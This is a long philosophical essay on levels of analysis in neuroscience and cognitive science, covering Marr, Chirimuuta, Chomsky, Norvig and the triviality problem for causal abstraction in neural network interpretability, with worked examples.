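In a computer, the properties that process information are cleanly separate from those that keep the machine intact, but in a brain they may be mixed together. Glia, which are very numerous cells that don't fire as neurons do, now appear to have a role in cognition, although neuroscientists long thought they only supported the metabolism of neurons. An aircraft engineer can safely treat air as a continuous fluid and ignore its molecules, but Chirimuuta doubts that a neuroscientist can as confidently ignore the chemistry of synapses.

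This is a good argument against assuming that brains have the levels of a computer, but it doesn't show that levels in general are imposed. The contrast with aircraft works only if air and brains really differ in how much their small-scale details matter. Likewise, when Chirimuuta warns that neat levels lead researchers to underestimate the density of interactions in the brain, she assumes that there is a fact about how dense they are. A realist could accept all her evidence and conclude that the brain has fewer clean levels than Marr hoped, or that only some parts of it have them.

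### What Chirimuuta denies

Chirimuuta makes a more general argument in her book *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), which she summarises in a blog post, *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*. Traditional realists think that the best theories of a mature science describe things as they are, independently of us. Scientists' models all fall short of this standard because they are full of simplifications. Since science is still successful, she concludes that the standard is wrong.

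She calls her alternative haptic realism, after the word for active touch. Researchers learn about the brain by handling it, and they shape what they handle to suit goals such as medicine and technology. They breed laboratory animals in which certain causes are easier to see, and build models to stand in for systems too complicated to understand directly. In her view, the things science lets us understand are therefore partly artefacts.

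Chirimuuta denies that scientific knowledge can be free of the scientist's contribution. She also denies that we should treat the patterns in simplified models as parts of nature itself. Haueis, in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, calls this second denial her formal idealism. She doesn't deny that brains exist, or that researchers interact with them and find causal dependencies reliable enough to be useful. She also doesn't tell neuroscientists to stop using levels. In her 2022 article, she allows them to keep their simplifications "without condemnation", as long as they don't take the success of these simplifications to show that brains are computers.

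Two of the replies that Haueis summarises are about realism. Zoe Drayson argues that a realist can accept complicated theories and irregular models, provided they give us knowledge of a world that doesn't depend on our minds. She adds that practical goals may explain how scientists came to know something without affecting whether it is true. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues point to a tension in Chirimuuta's position. She says that researchers interact with brains, and interaction is a causal notion. They argue that these causal relations either depend on our minds or don't, so she can't remain neutral about what is real.

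Her general argument also fails to distinguish abstraction, which leaves something out, from idealisation, which adds something false. Levels mostly involve abstraction. In the four-cell building, the average temperature of a pair leaves out the difference between its two cells, but the law about averages is exactly true. So a description can be incomplete, and convenient for humans, without being false.

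Idealisations are harder for a realist to accept. In *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, Zednik discusses John Hummel and Irving Biederman's model of how people recognise objects, in which certain links carry signals infinitely fast. No brain has such links. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf argues that Hummel and Biederman had no clear intention of replacing these links, since the links help us understand what synchronised firing contributes. Zednik expects researchers to replace them once they want the model to predict finer details, such as reaction times. He relies on David Kaplan and Craver's rule that the variables of an explanatory model should correspond to features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations in it.

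A realist about levels can adopt this rule and believe only the parts of a model that satisfy it. Chirimuuta would answer that even those parts reflect how we investigated them. But she says the same about most of science, so her claim gives no reason to trust a description of neurons more than a description of an algorithm. Any special doubt about levels of analysis would have to come from facts about brains.

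Neuroscientists now also use artificial neural networks as stand-ins for parts of the brain. Chirimuuta argues that comparing the brain to machines was attractive because people understood the machines, and that the makers of a trained network don't understand it in that way. On this view, comparing the brain to a network doesn't have the same appeal, even though networks might seem a better match because they lack the tidy modules of older machines.

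### Has Marr's scheme been useful?

A pragmatist judges levels by how useful they are to investigators, and neuroscientists disagree about how useful Marr's have been. In 2024 the *Journal of Physiology* published two opposing articles that grew out of a debate at the University of Cambridge. Pillow (2024) argues against the levels in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*. He once taught them with enthusiasm, but lost faith in them partly because of what happened to Marr's own theory of vision.

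Marr wanted to find edges in an image by looking for "zero-crossings". Suppose the brightness along a row of points is 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50. The steps between neighbouring points are 0, 10, 20, 10 and 0, and the changes between those steps are 10, 10, −10 and −10. The sign changes in the middle of the steepest step, from 20 to 40, and this zero-crossing marks the edge. Marr hoped to build up from such edges to a "2½-D sketch", a description of how the visible surfaces lie relative to the viewer. Pillow calls these ideas dead ends of computer vision. Programs that learn from large collections of images have overtaken them, and he thinks that this kind of learning doesn't fit neatly into Marr's three levels.

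He accepts that starting from the computation can work for simple problems, such as locating a sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that signals from the two ears pass along delay lines to cells that respond when both signals arrive together, so the position of the responding cell indicates the sound's direction. Experimental evidence for such circuits came much later. But it is difficult even to state usefully what function someone computes when she recognises a chair.

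Pillow also doubts that the levels can be separated, because a neural network's layout and training rule often determine what it can compute. He thinks researchers could place recurrent networks, in which activations feed back into the network, at any of Marr's three levels, depending on how they frame the problem. He notes that others have proposed lists with more or fewer levels. Naud and Longtin (2023), in *Connecting levels of analysis in the computational era*, for example, propose observations, models, algorithms and functions. They find this list useful mainly for the pragmatic reason that it helps physiologists, physicists, engineers and psychologists organise their work together.

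Máté Lengyel wrote the article in favour of Marr's scheme. Mueller and Palmer, in *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, describe Lengyel's approach as pluralistic and as building on Marr's original insight. A pluralist doesn't have to defend exactly three levels, so the existence of longer and shorter lists is not much of a problem. The failure of Marr's vision programme is a more serious problem, but it counts mainly against his advice to begin with the computational level. Engineers have built programs that recognise objects without first stating the function that the programs should compute. The finished programs may still compute a particular function, and it may still be possible to ask why that function suits the task.

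Pillow doesn't want to discard the levels, and says only that they have proved less useful than people hoped. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* reports widespread but not universal agreement that Marr's framework is valuable.

*The myth of the Bayesian brain* describes how Marr's framework can be worse than useless. According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the brain combines its expectations with new evidence as probability theory prescribes. The paper accuses supporters of moving between Marr's levels to avoid awkward evidence, which makes the framework "a rhetorical escape hatch". For instance, if experiments don't show neurons doing the calculations, a supporter can say that the theory concerns only the computational level.

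That escape doesn't work for claims like Marr's, because a claim about what a system really computes can be false, whatever level it belongs to. Marr wanted to identify the function that the visual system really computes, even if in idealised form. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, contrast this with Bayesian models, which specify the function that a system should compute and assume that the system comes close to it.

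### What would be missing without each level

Bechtel and Shagrir defend Marr by describing what we would fail to understand if we dropped one of his levels. For the computational level, their main example is a circuit that helps control the eyes. Its input represents how fast the eye is moving and its output represents where the eye should be, so the circuit integrates velocity over time. For example, if the eye turns at 100 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second, the output must change by an amount that represents 5 degrees. In cats, monkeys and goldfish, the circuit for horizontal movements appears to lie in two small regions of the brainstem.

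An anatomist could describe every neuron in this circuit without explaining why integration is the right thing for it to compute. It is right because an eye's position is the integral of its velocity, so the circuit's signals are related to each other in the same way as the things they represent. A circuit that factorised numbers wouldn't move the eyes to the right place. To understand why integration is right, a researcher has to look beyond the circuit to the eyes.

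Bechtel and Shagrir direct their case for the algorithmic level at people who think that the details of neurons explain everything. Engineers know that the same parts can do different things when arranged differently, and that an arrangement can produce the same result with different parts. In Bechtel and Shagrir's example from cell biology, two components suppress each other, so while the first is active, it keeps the second from shutting it off. Computer models show that, over a broad range of conditions, this arrangement works as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has fallen much lower.

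A biologist can know this without knowing which molecules are involved. If there were no such principles, she would have to simulate every mechanism from equations for all its parts, and the simulation would be her only explanation. She still needs the implementational level, because the switch works only with parts that meet certain conditions, and many details of its behaviour depend on the particular parts.

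The three levels answer different questions, and no answer makes another unnecessary. That is a good reason to apply all three widely and to deny that any one is privileged. But a pragmatist could accept all this, since an investigator may need several tools that can't replace each other. The argument supports fidelity only when combined with evidence about a particular system.

There is such evidence for the eye-movement circuit. Recordings showed velocity signals going in and position signals coming out, and the relation between an eye's velocity and its position doesn't depend on anyone studying it. Bechtel and Shagrir admit that a match between brain and world is never exact, so researchers have to judge how close is close enough. The same circuit would also have a different job if its output went somewhere other than the eyes, but this makes its job depend on its connections, not on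 what an observer calls it.

The example is unusually favourable because scientists already knew how velocity and position are related. Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr was too optimistic in expecting such facts about the environment to always be apparent. When they aren't, a researcher may misidentify the task and so look for an algorithm for a task the system doesn't perform.

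## What is Chomsky's view of levels, and is insight a good test?

The linguist Noam Chomsky, who was Marr's colleague at MIT, agrees with him that a researcher should start by asking what a system does. But he thinks Marr's three levels suit vision better than language or arithmetic. He also believes that an abstract theory of the mind can be true of the brain before anyone knows how the brain carries it out. He argues from the history of chemistry that this is normal in science.

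### Knowledge without an algorithm

In *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong*, Katz (2012) asked Chomsky why the brain has been so hard to understand. Chomsky answered that neuroscientists may have been looking for the wrong things. He sympathises with the cognitive scientist Randy Gallistel, who studies how insects navigate. Ants use path integration, which means keeping a running total of the distances and directions they have walked. A brain that does this needs some way to store a value, find it again and read it. Chomsky doubts that studying only how connections between neurons grow stronger will reveal the parts that do these jobs. He adds that biologists had the full wiring diagram of a worm with about 300 neurons and still couldn't predict what the worm would do.

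Katz suggested that working from the computational level down was too strict a rule for real science. Chomsky replied that this level comes first logically, but research doesn't have to start there, since a discovery about mechanisms can change a theory of what they compute.

Chomsky disagrees with Marr about which systems have an algorithmic level. Vision is an input system that processes images, so we can ask what steps it follows. Chomsky thinks a person's knowledge of arithmetic is different. Two rules, x + 0 = x and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1, determine every sum of whole numbers, including 7 + 6 = 13, but not how anyone gets the answer. One child counts up six places from 7. Another uses a method Chomsky learned in kindergarten, taking 3 from the 6 to bring the 7 up to 10 and then adding the remaining 3. A third remembers that the answer is 13. On Chomsky's account, these are different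 algorithms for using the same knowledge. He thinks it is a category mistake to ask for the algorithm of the knowledge itself, because knowledge isn't a process.

He says the same about language. A speaker's grammar, in his sense, is a system in the brain that determines the sound and meaning of an unlimited number of sentences. Speaking and listening are processes that use this system, and they have algorithms. The grammar has a computational level and a physical basis, with no algorithmic level between them.

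Some evidence suggests that knowledge can exist without the ability to use it fully. Chicks of some species learn their song well before they can sing it, and human infants understand far more than they can say. If speaking and listening use the same grammar, a complete account of either process would still not be an account of the grammar.

Marr classed Chomsky's grammar as a computational theory because it specifies what structure a sentence has, not how people work that structure out. So they agreed about what kind of theory a grammar is. But Marr would look for the algorithm next, while Chomsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent scientist could go straight from the grammar to its basis in the brain, though watching people use language may provide helpful clues.

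This seems right about rules on paper but less convincing about a brain. Marr's algorithmic level covers representations as well as procedures. A child who has memorised a table of sums differs from one who has learned a rule, even when neither is calculating anything. Knowledge has to be stored in some form, and which form is a question for the algorithmic level.

Chomsky had come close to this question in *Linguistics and Brain Science* (2000). He describes a language as a procedure that generates infinitely many expressions, and reports a dispute over whether to interpret the procedure as building expressions step by step or as setting conditions that finished expressions must meet. He thinks there is evidence that bears on the dispute, even though it can look like arguing over whether 25 is the square of 5 or 5 is the square root of 25. But he admits to being puzzled about what it would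 mean for a brain to have one procedure and not another that is formally equivalent. If there is a fact about which procedure a brain has, a theory of someone's grammar has to include more than which expressions the grammar generates.

### What "psychological reality" means

Linguists used to argue whether grammars were "psychologically real" or merely neat summaries of sentences. *Methodological Bases of a Progressive Mentalism* (Botha, 1979) discusses an example that Chomsky published in 1976. English speakers accept "Violins are easy to play sonatas on" and the question "What violins are easy to play sonatas on?", but they reject "What sonatas are violins easy to play on?"

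To explain the pattern, Chomsky proposes that English forms such questions by moving a phrase like "what sonatas" to the front, and that a phrase generally can't move out of a clause that already begins with a word such as "which" or "who". He analyses "to play sonatas on" as a clause of this kind, with a hidden "which" at its start, so "what sonatas" is trapped inside it. He then attributes psychological reality to the hidden structure and to the mental computations that apply to it. By this he means only that he is tentatively proposing that his theory is true.

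Chomsky (1980) kept this definition in *Rules and Representations*, and Smith (1999) takes its wording, "truth of a certain theory", as a motto in *Psychological reality*. Chomsky's book also distinguishes knowledge of a language from knowledge of how to use it. So a theory that explains the facts about sentences better than its rivals doesn't have to pass a separate test to count as real.

Chomsky therefore rejects the idea that only laboratory experiments can reveal what is in the mind. In one kind of experiment, people hear a click during a sentence and say where it occurred, and their errors seem to reflect the boundaries between phrases. According to a passage quoted in *Chomsky 1992 (part 2)*, he would trust ordinary linguistic evidence about those boundaries over the click results because it is more compelling and belongs to a richer explanatory theory. He allows that click experiments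 could one day become reliable enough to settle doubtful cases.

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books observed that most grammarians want only an analysis of language, whereas Chomsky calls himself a psychological realist. Pylyshyn (1988), in a talk also called *Rules and Representations*, agrees with that label and credits Chomsky with bringing realism back to psychology after behaviourism. Chomsky thinks that if the best theory of a mental ability includes a certain representation, we have no more reason to doubt that the representation exists than a physicist has to doubt a hypothesis supported by equally good evidence. In his view, it doesn't matter that we can't picture how the representation could occur in a brain, or that a theory nobody has yet formulated might fit the same facts.

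Chomsky's realism is about an abstract description. In the 1976 article, he says that a grammar states "abstract conditions that unknown mechanisms must meet". In *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, he draws a comparison with nineteenth-century chemists, who wrote about benzene rings without knowing what physical things they were. When they said that the world contains benzene rings, they meant that its basic constituents, whatever they are, are "correctly described in these terms at this level of abstraction". Chomsky thinks we make a similar claim about the brain when we talk about mental representations.

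Pylyshyn complains that this leaves unclear how much of a grammar is supposed to be true. A linguist might claim only that the rules as a whole predict which sentences people accept. She might instead claim that each rule corresponds to something separate in the head, so that a set of 30 rules and a set of 40 would describe different brains even if they allowed the same sentences. Or she might claim that the symbols in each rule are physically encoded, as they are when a computer reads a stored program.

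People can follow a rule without encoding it. The visual system behaves as though it assumes that light usually comes from above, but nobody thinks it consults a stored sentence saying so. Pylyshyn thought there was good evidence that people encode the structure of a sentence as they analyse it. But he knew of no argument that they encode the rules of grammar, and he thought a realist like Chomsky couldn't remain neutral about whether they do. This criticism seems fair, because the claim that the theory is true is clear only once we know which features of the theory are meant to match features of the brain.

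### Chemistry before quantum physics

Chomsky trusts abstract theories before anyone can connect them to lower-level science mainly because of what happened to chemistry. In the early twentieth century, distinguished scientists, some of them Nobel Prize winners, regarded chemistry as a calculating device for organising and predicting the results of reactions. They didn't think it described anything real, because nobody could reduce it to physics. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1929 that chemical laws could not at present be reduced to physical ones.

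The trouble turned out to be in the physics. Physicists changed their theory radically in the 1920s, and in the following decade Linus Pauling and others connected the new quantum physics to a chemistry that had hardly changed. Chomsky calls this unification and distinguishes it from reduction, in which scientists explain a higher-level theory using an existing lower-level science. He accepts that reduction sometimes happens. Biologists reduced part of their subject to chemistry a few years later, but they reduced it to the new physical chemistry.

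Chomsky thinks psychology and neuroscience may be in the same position. If linguists can't find anything in current neuroscience that corresponds to a grammar, that may be because neuroscientists haven't yet found the right properties of the brain. This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses a theory of grammar because it doesn't fit what we know about neurons, but it gives us little reason to believe any particular theory. Physicists also failed to find anything corresponding to some abstractions that turned out not to exist, and before the science is finished, it can be hard to tell those cases from ones where the right properties haven't been found yet.

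Chomsky's position also differs from the usual defence of levels, which appeals to multiple realisation. Some philosophers say that cognitive science should ignore what a mind is made of, so that a good theory would apply equally to brains and suitably programmed machines. Chomsky objects that no chemist ever wanted a chemistry general enough to cover worlds with different physical laws. He ignores cells because so little is known about how they carry out a grammar. If someone discovered that cells could implement one version of the recursive procedure but not another, he would want linguists to take notice.

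### Does Chomsky judge levels by insight?

In none of the passages discussed here does Chomsky state as a rule that we should judge a level by the insight it gives. People sometimes credit him with this view, but it is an interpretation assembled from several texts. When Katz asked what happens if genes are the wrong level of abstraction for explaining how an organism develops, Chomsky said only that there is no algorithm for answering such questions and that "you try". In a 1992 passage quoted in *Chomsky 1992 (Part 4)*, he imagines studying a person's brain as part of a larger system that includes the surroundings. If that "proves to yield insight" into how people use language, he says, it might change how we study language and psychology. This is close to judging a level by its insight, but it concerns where to draw the boundaries of a system, not Marr's levels.

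Chomsky's contrast between understanding and prediction also supports this interpretation. He imagines replacing a physics department with a large computer that analyses endless video of what happens outside a window. He grants that it would predict the next scene better than physicists could. But it wouldn't explain anything, and he thinks the same of programs that learn to approximate the text of a newspaper archive. Physicists since Galileo have instead looked for a few principles behind the central cases and added the complications later.

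One of Chomsky's examples shows what he means by an explanation. In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", the adverb goes with "swim", even though "fly" is closer and makes more sense, and finding the nearest verb would be an easier computation. Chomsky proposes that the system behind grammar uses only the arrangement of words into phrases, not their order. That would also explain why people treat an invented language as a puzzle if its rule for negation involves changing the third word. He mentions evidence that they can work out the rule, but that the usual language areas of the brain aren't active when they do.

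An explanation like this rules out some possibilities. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3*, Marcus quotes a 2022 joke of Chomsky's about a physicist who announces a two-word theory that accounts for everything, "Anything goes". A theory that allowed every possible language equally would fit every existing language, but it would not explain why children learn these languages and not others.

### When insight is evidence

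Insight might just be a pleasant feeling, and Chomsky gives the best example of how that feeling can mislead. For centuries, learned people were satisfied with the explanation that a cup falls and steam rises because each seeks its natural place. That explanation was wrong, and Galileo made progress by finding such ordinary events puzzling.

An experiment can mislead in the same way. Around 1640, someone dried and weighed soil, planted a willow branch in it, and gave it only water. After the tree had grown, the dried soil weighed as much as before, so water seemed to have turned into wood. The reasoning is easy to follow and the measurements were sound, but nobody yet knew that plants also take in carbon dioxide from the air.

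A theory can also succeed greatly without making the world easier to understand. Newton's contemporaries expected to explain nature as a machine whose parts push on each other, but gravity acted across empty space. Newton himself thought this absurd and spent years looking for a way around it. Chomsky concludes that scientists gradually gave up on making the world understandable and settled for theories that people can understand. Scarfe, Duggar and Saba (2022) summarise their interview with him in similar terms in *The Ghost in the Machine and the Limits of Human Understanding*.

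So if insight is to be evidence of truth, it has to be something other than satisfaction. A better candidate is a simple theory's ability to survive tests it could easily have failed. Suppose a ball starts from rest on a slope and has rolled 1, 4, 9 and 16 units after one, two, three and four seconds. A formula with four adjustable numbers can fit any four measurements, so its perfect fit is no evidence for it. Galileo's law, that distance grows with the square of time, has only one adjustable number. If the last measurement had been 20 instead of 16, no value of that number would have made the law fit all four. Its success is evidence because most possible results would have refuted it, whether or not anyone finds the law illuminating.

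False assumptions can be useful too, as when physicists study a frictionless plane. On a slope of 30 degrees, a block without friction accelerates at 50% of the rate of free fall. If friction is a tenth as strong as the force pressing the block against the slope, it accelerates at about 41%, and if friction is a hundredth as strong, at about 49%. No real slope is frictionless, but the smoother the slope, the closer the block comes to doing what the simple theory predicts. The theory correctly describes what gravity contributes, and physicists can add friction afterwards. They can't correct the idea that cups seek their natural place in a comparable way. When an idealised theory of the mind gives insight, a realist should therefore ask whether its predictions improve as researchers remove the complications it ignores.

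### Whose insight?

People differ in what they find illuminating. Smith points out that hardly anyone objects to the claim that English speakers have a rule putting verbs before their objects, because they can hear that "John onions eats" is wrong. But people do object when a linguist says that "John was too clever to catch" contains three silent elements. If an explanation were true whenever it made sense to its audience, that analysis would be true for linguists and false for nearly everyone else.

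In a 2014 paper, *The Subjective Meaning of Cognitive Architecture*, the cognitive scientist Sashank Varma distinguished a level's objective meaning, which is how it helps a model correspond to what minds do, from its subjective meaning, which is how it helps cognitive scientists understand minds. Varma uses subjective meaning to argue against eliminating higher levels in favour of lower ones, because scientists would lose understanding. A pragmatist can accept this argument, as with Bechtel and Shagrir's case for keeping all three levels, because a level could help scientists think clearly and still misdescribe the brain.

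Chomsky connects science to human abilities. He says that chemistry was real before it was unified with physics, in the only sense of "real" we have, because it was part of the best account of the world that human intelligence had produced. This sounds close to Chirimuuta's view that scientific knowledge always includes a contribution from the scientist, but the world can have structure that we can't understand. Chomsky has often used the example of a rat that can't learn to run a maze if the correct turns depend on prime numbers. The maze has that structure even though the rat will never discover it. Similarly, human limits may determine which true descriptions of the brain we find, but they don't make those descriptions true.

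### Norvig's defence of statistical models

If insight requires a human who understands, a model could be faithful to language without giving anyone insight. This is one way to see the disagreement between Chomsky and Peter Norvig. Chomsky criticised statistical AI at an MIT symposium in 2011, and Norvig, then Google's director of research, replied. According to Katz, Norvig defended statistical models and argued that AI researchers' methods and idea of progress are not far from those of other sciences.

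In his essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, Norvig agrees that success in engineering isn't the goal of science, but he thinks such success is evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He also agrees that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by reading them one at a time. He suggests studying how the model behaves, including where it succeeds, where it fails, and how it improves with more data.

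Norvig's point about evidence is strong, and the example of the rolling ball supports it. A model that has only memorised its data is like the formula with four adjustable numbers. A model that also predicts sentences that weren't in its data has passed a test it could have failed, so it must have captured some regularity in the language. Chomsky's imaginary computer at the window would have done the same, but it wouldn't provide a statement of the regularity that a person could use to explain why one thing happened and not another.

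Language models have since made this argument harder to dismiss. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist, points out that they produce sentences with several embedded clauses and make few apparent agreement mistakes. They also succeed at tasks that formal theories of grammar haven't attempted, such as keeping a conversation coherent. Some have scored above 90% on questions that require knowledge of the world, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big."

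Bever, Chomsky and colleagues (2023) reply that the study of language has to begin with what speakers know, whereas deep neural networks depend on what speakers do. This repeats Chomsky's distinction between knowledge and use, and it gives a reason not to treat a network's success as a theory of the human mind. But the distinction doesn't show that the network lacks grammatical structure. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find out, as with the network that adds.

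### What is a successful grammar true of?

The philosopher Michael Devitt raises a similar doubt about Chomsky's own theories. In *Linguistics is not Psychology*, he attributes to Chomsky a "Representational Thesis", according to which speakers represent the rules of their language in a special faculty of the mind. On this view, they derive their judgements of grammaticality from those rules. Devitt denies that a grammar's success shows this. He thinks a grammar is a theory of the expressions that speakers produce, and that speakers' minds must work in a way that respects its rules but need not represent them.

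When a honeybee dances on the comb, the angle of its run from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. An observer who knows this understands something important about the dances and can interpret ones she has never seen before, but she still doesn't know how a bee's brain produces the angle. Chomsky also uses bees as an example, and says that discoveries about their communication set conditions that any account of their cells has to meet. Devitt could agree. The dispute is about whether a grammar describes the mechanism in any more detail, which is what Pylyshyn wanted Chomsky to say.

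Slezak (2007) replies that Devitt is repeating the most persistent objection to the psychological reality of grammars, which Quine and Stich both made in 1972 and Searle repeated in 1980. But an old objection can still be right, and the history of psycholinguistics gives this one some support. Early researchers hoped that people processed sentences by applying a grammar's rules one after another, which would make sentences with longer derivations harder to process. Pylyshyn calls the failure of this idea decisive. The grammars had explained a great deal about which sentences are possible, but they were a poor guide to what listeners do.

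Chomsky can say that a grammar describes what speakers know, not the steps listeners take. That may be true, but if reaction times don't count against a grammar, some other evidence about the brain or behaviour must be able to. Otherwise, the claim about the mind adds nothing to the claim about sentences. Botha made a similar objection in 1979, arguing that Chomsky's claims about the mind were too indeterminate to be empirical by Chomsky's own standards.

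Evidence from people's errors could show that a grammar divides the mind in the right places, which its success in explaining sentences can't show alone. Pylyshyn mentions that people sometimes fail to follow one particular rule, which is a reason to think the rule corresponds to something separate in the head. Children's errors may help as well. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince argued that forms such as "breaked" and "broke" come from different processes competing to change the same verb.

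## Can any neural network be said to run any algorithm?

To find an algorithm inside a network, a researcher has to match the network's activations with the algorithm's variables. If any matching is allowed, she can find almost any algorithm in almost any system, and she learns nothing about how the system works by doing so. Philosophers noticed this problem long before anyone tried to interpret a language model.

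### Walls that run programs

In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. The philosopher John Searle made the same point in 1992 by claiming that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

A traffic light shows how such arguments work. Suppose the light is red, green, amber and then red again, for one second each. A wall that is slowly cooling is in a different physical state in each of those seconds. Number these states 1 to 4, and map states 1 and 4 to "red", state 2 to "green" and state 3 to "amber". Under this mapping, the wall goes through the same sequence as the light. The mapping relies only on the wall's states all being different, so a longer one could match the wall with a word processor.

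If such a table were enough, no claim about which algorithm a system runs could be false, and realism about the algorithmic level would be empty. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that the system must also be one that would have gone through the right states if its inputs had been different. Suppose the traffic light has a pedestrian button, and pressing it while the light was green would have made the light change sooner. The table lists only what the wall actually did, so it doesn't cover what the wall would have done if someone had pressed a button.

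Chalmers found that this requirement is too weak by itself. An object that contains a clock and a dial with enough positions can meet it for any machine that takes no input and whose states have no parts. He therefore described computations as having states with several components, and required each component to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. In a decimal cash register, for example, the digit in each column and the carry must each have their own part of the machine, and changing the part for the carry must change the next digit as the rules of addition require. We have no reason to expect a wall to contain parts related in this way.

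### Matching interventions

Chalmers argues that a system implements a computation only if the causal relations among the system's parts mirror the computation's structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this idea precise with two models. The low-level model L could be a neural network, with a variable for each unit. The high-level model H could be an algorithm, with a variable for each intermediate result. Running a model gives each of its variables a value.

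An intervention i on L sets some of its variables to chosen values, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H. The alignment map τ translates states of L into values of H's variables. H is a causal abstraction of L if, for every intervention on L that has a match,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

A researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. She then makes the matching intervention on the algorithm and runs that. If the network runs the algorithm, the two results must agree. For example, if a cash register really works in decimal, forcing its tens wheel to show 6 must have the same effect on the total as writing a 6 in the tens column on paper.

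Researchers usually use interchange interventions to test whether a network runs a given algorithm. They run the network on one input, but replace the activations of some units with the values those units have on another input. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the answers agree.

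### Three gates and thirteen variables

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Humans and chimpanzees can do this task, but no one has shown that other primates can.

Three XNOR gates can do the task. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Gate B1 compares the first pair, B2 compares the second, and C compares the outputs of B1 and B2.

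The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and an output. Each unit replaces a negative sum with zero. For inputs x1 to x4, the units of the first hidden layer compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3. If the two inputs in a pair match, both of the pair's units are 0. Otherwise, one of them is 1. Let s1 be the sum of the first two units and s2 the sum of the last two. The second hidden layer computes s1 − s2, s2 − s1, s1 and s2. The output unit adds the first two of these and subtracts 0.99 times each of the other two.

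The alignment map gives B1 the value 1 if the first two hidden units are equal, and B2 the value 1 if the last two are equal. It gives C the value 1 if the output is 0. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm.

For input (1,1,0,1), the first hidden layer is (0,0,0,1), so s1 is 0 and s2 is 1. The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates to C = 0. The algorithm's gates also give C = 0, since B1 is 1 and B2 is 0. If we replace the values of the last two hidden units with their values for input (1,1,0,0), both 0, the output falls to 0 and C becomes 1. The matching swap in the algorithm sets B2 to 1, which also changes C from 0 to 1.

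| | First hidden layer | Output | Translated C | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1,1,0,1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | B1 = 1, B2 = 0, C = 0 |
| After the swap | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | B1 = 1, B2 = 1, C = 1 |

The match holds for every swap of this kind. Before the output unit removes negative values, its sum is |s1 − s2| − 0.99(s1 + s2). This is 0.01 if exactly one pair differs, 0 if neither does, and −1.98 if both do. The last two weights must be negative, although at least one copy of the paper gives them as 0.99. With positive weights, input (1,0,0,1) would produce 1.98 and so the wrong answer.

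The match covers only values that the network produces for some input. No input sets both units of a pair to 1. If a researcher set both units of the first pair to 1, the map would treat them as equal and give B1 the value 1, but the network would respond as it does when the two units differ. The three gates correctly describe how the network behaves within its normal range, but not under every possible intervention.

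Trained networks are rarely this tidy. When Geiger and others trained a network on a version of this task, they couldn't match the gates with groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the space of a layer's activations, which means describing the layer with new variables, each a weighted sum of the units' activations.

For example, suppose a layer stores two features, p and q, in two units whose activations are p + q and p − q. For one input, p is 1 and q is 0, so both units are at 1. For another, p is 0 and q is 1, so the units are at 1 and −1. Swapping only the first unit's activation between the inputs changes nothing, and swapping only the second's changes both features. But half the sum of the two activations is p, and half their difference is q. A researcher can therefore calculate the first input's p and q, change only p to 0, and convert the features back into activations, which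 sets both units to 0.

### When the map does the work

Rotation changes the description of the network only slightly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the change can be. Geiger and colleagues use another machine that solves the task to show why this is a problem. One part of the machine, D1, compares the first pair of inputs, but no other part uses the result. Another part, D2, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step.

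This machine never compares the second pair separately, but anyone who knows D1 and D2 can work out B2, because B2 is 1 exactly when they agree. So the machine's states translate perfectly into states of the three gates. To imitate setting B1 to 0, however, a researcher has to fix D1 at 0 and also rewire D2 to indicate whether the second pair differs, because setting D1 alone has no effect on the answer. It is natural to conclude that this machine doesn't run the three-gate algorithm, and that the rewiring adds a connection the machine lacks.

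Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that causal abstraction becomes trivial if alignment maps are unrestricted. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network under interchange interventions, given five assumptions. The network must already solve the task. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations, and for every possible output, it must have some activations that would produce that output. The network must also be large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit in the right order, with at least one unit left over in every layer.

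The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Since each input has its own activations, the map can identify the input from them, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store that value in one part of the layer and the remaining information about the input in another. After a swap, the value and the remaining information may come from different inputs, and their combination may not match any state the network normally reaches. In that case, the map can translate the combination into any activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts. The assumption about outputs guarantees that such activations exist.

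As with the list that matches random flickering on a grid to a chess game, the algorithm comes from the table and not from the network. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of the old triviality argument. Chalmers's requirements don't rule out the map, because it supplies a separate variable for each component and satisfies all of these counterfactuals.

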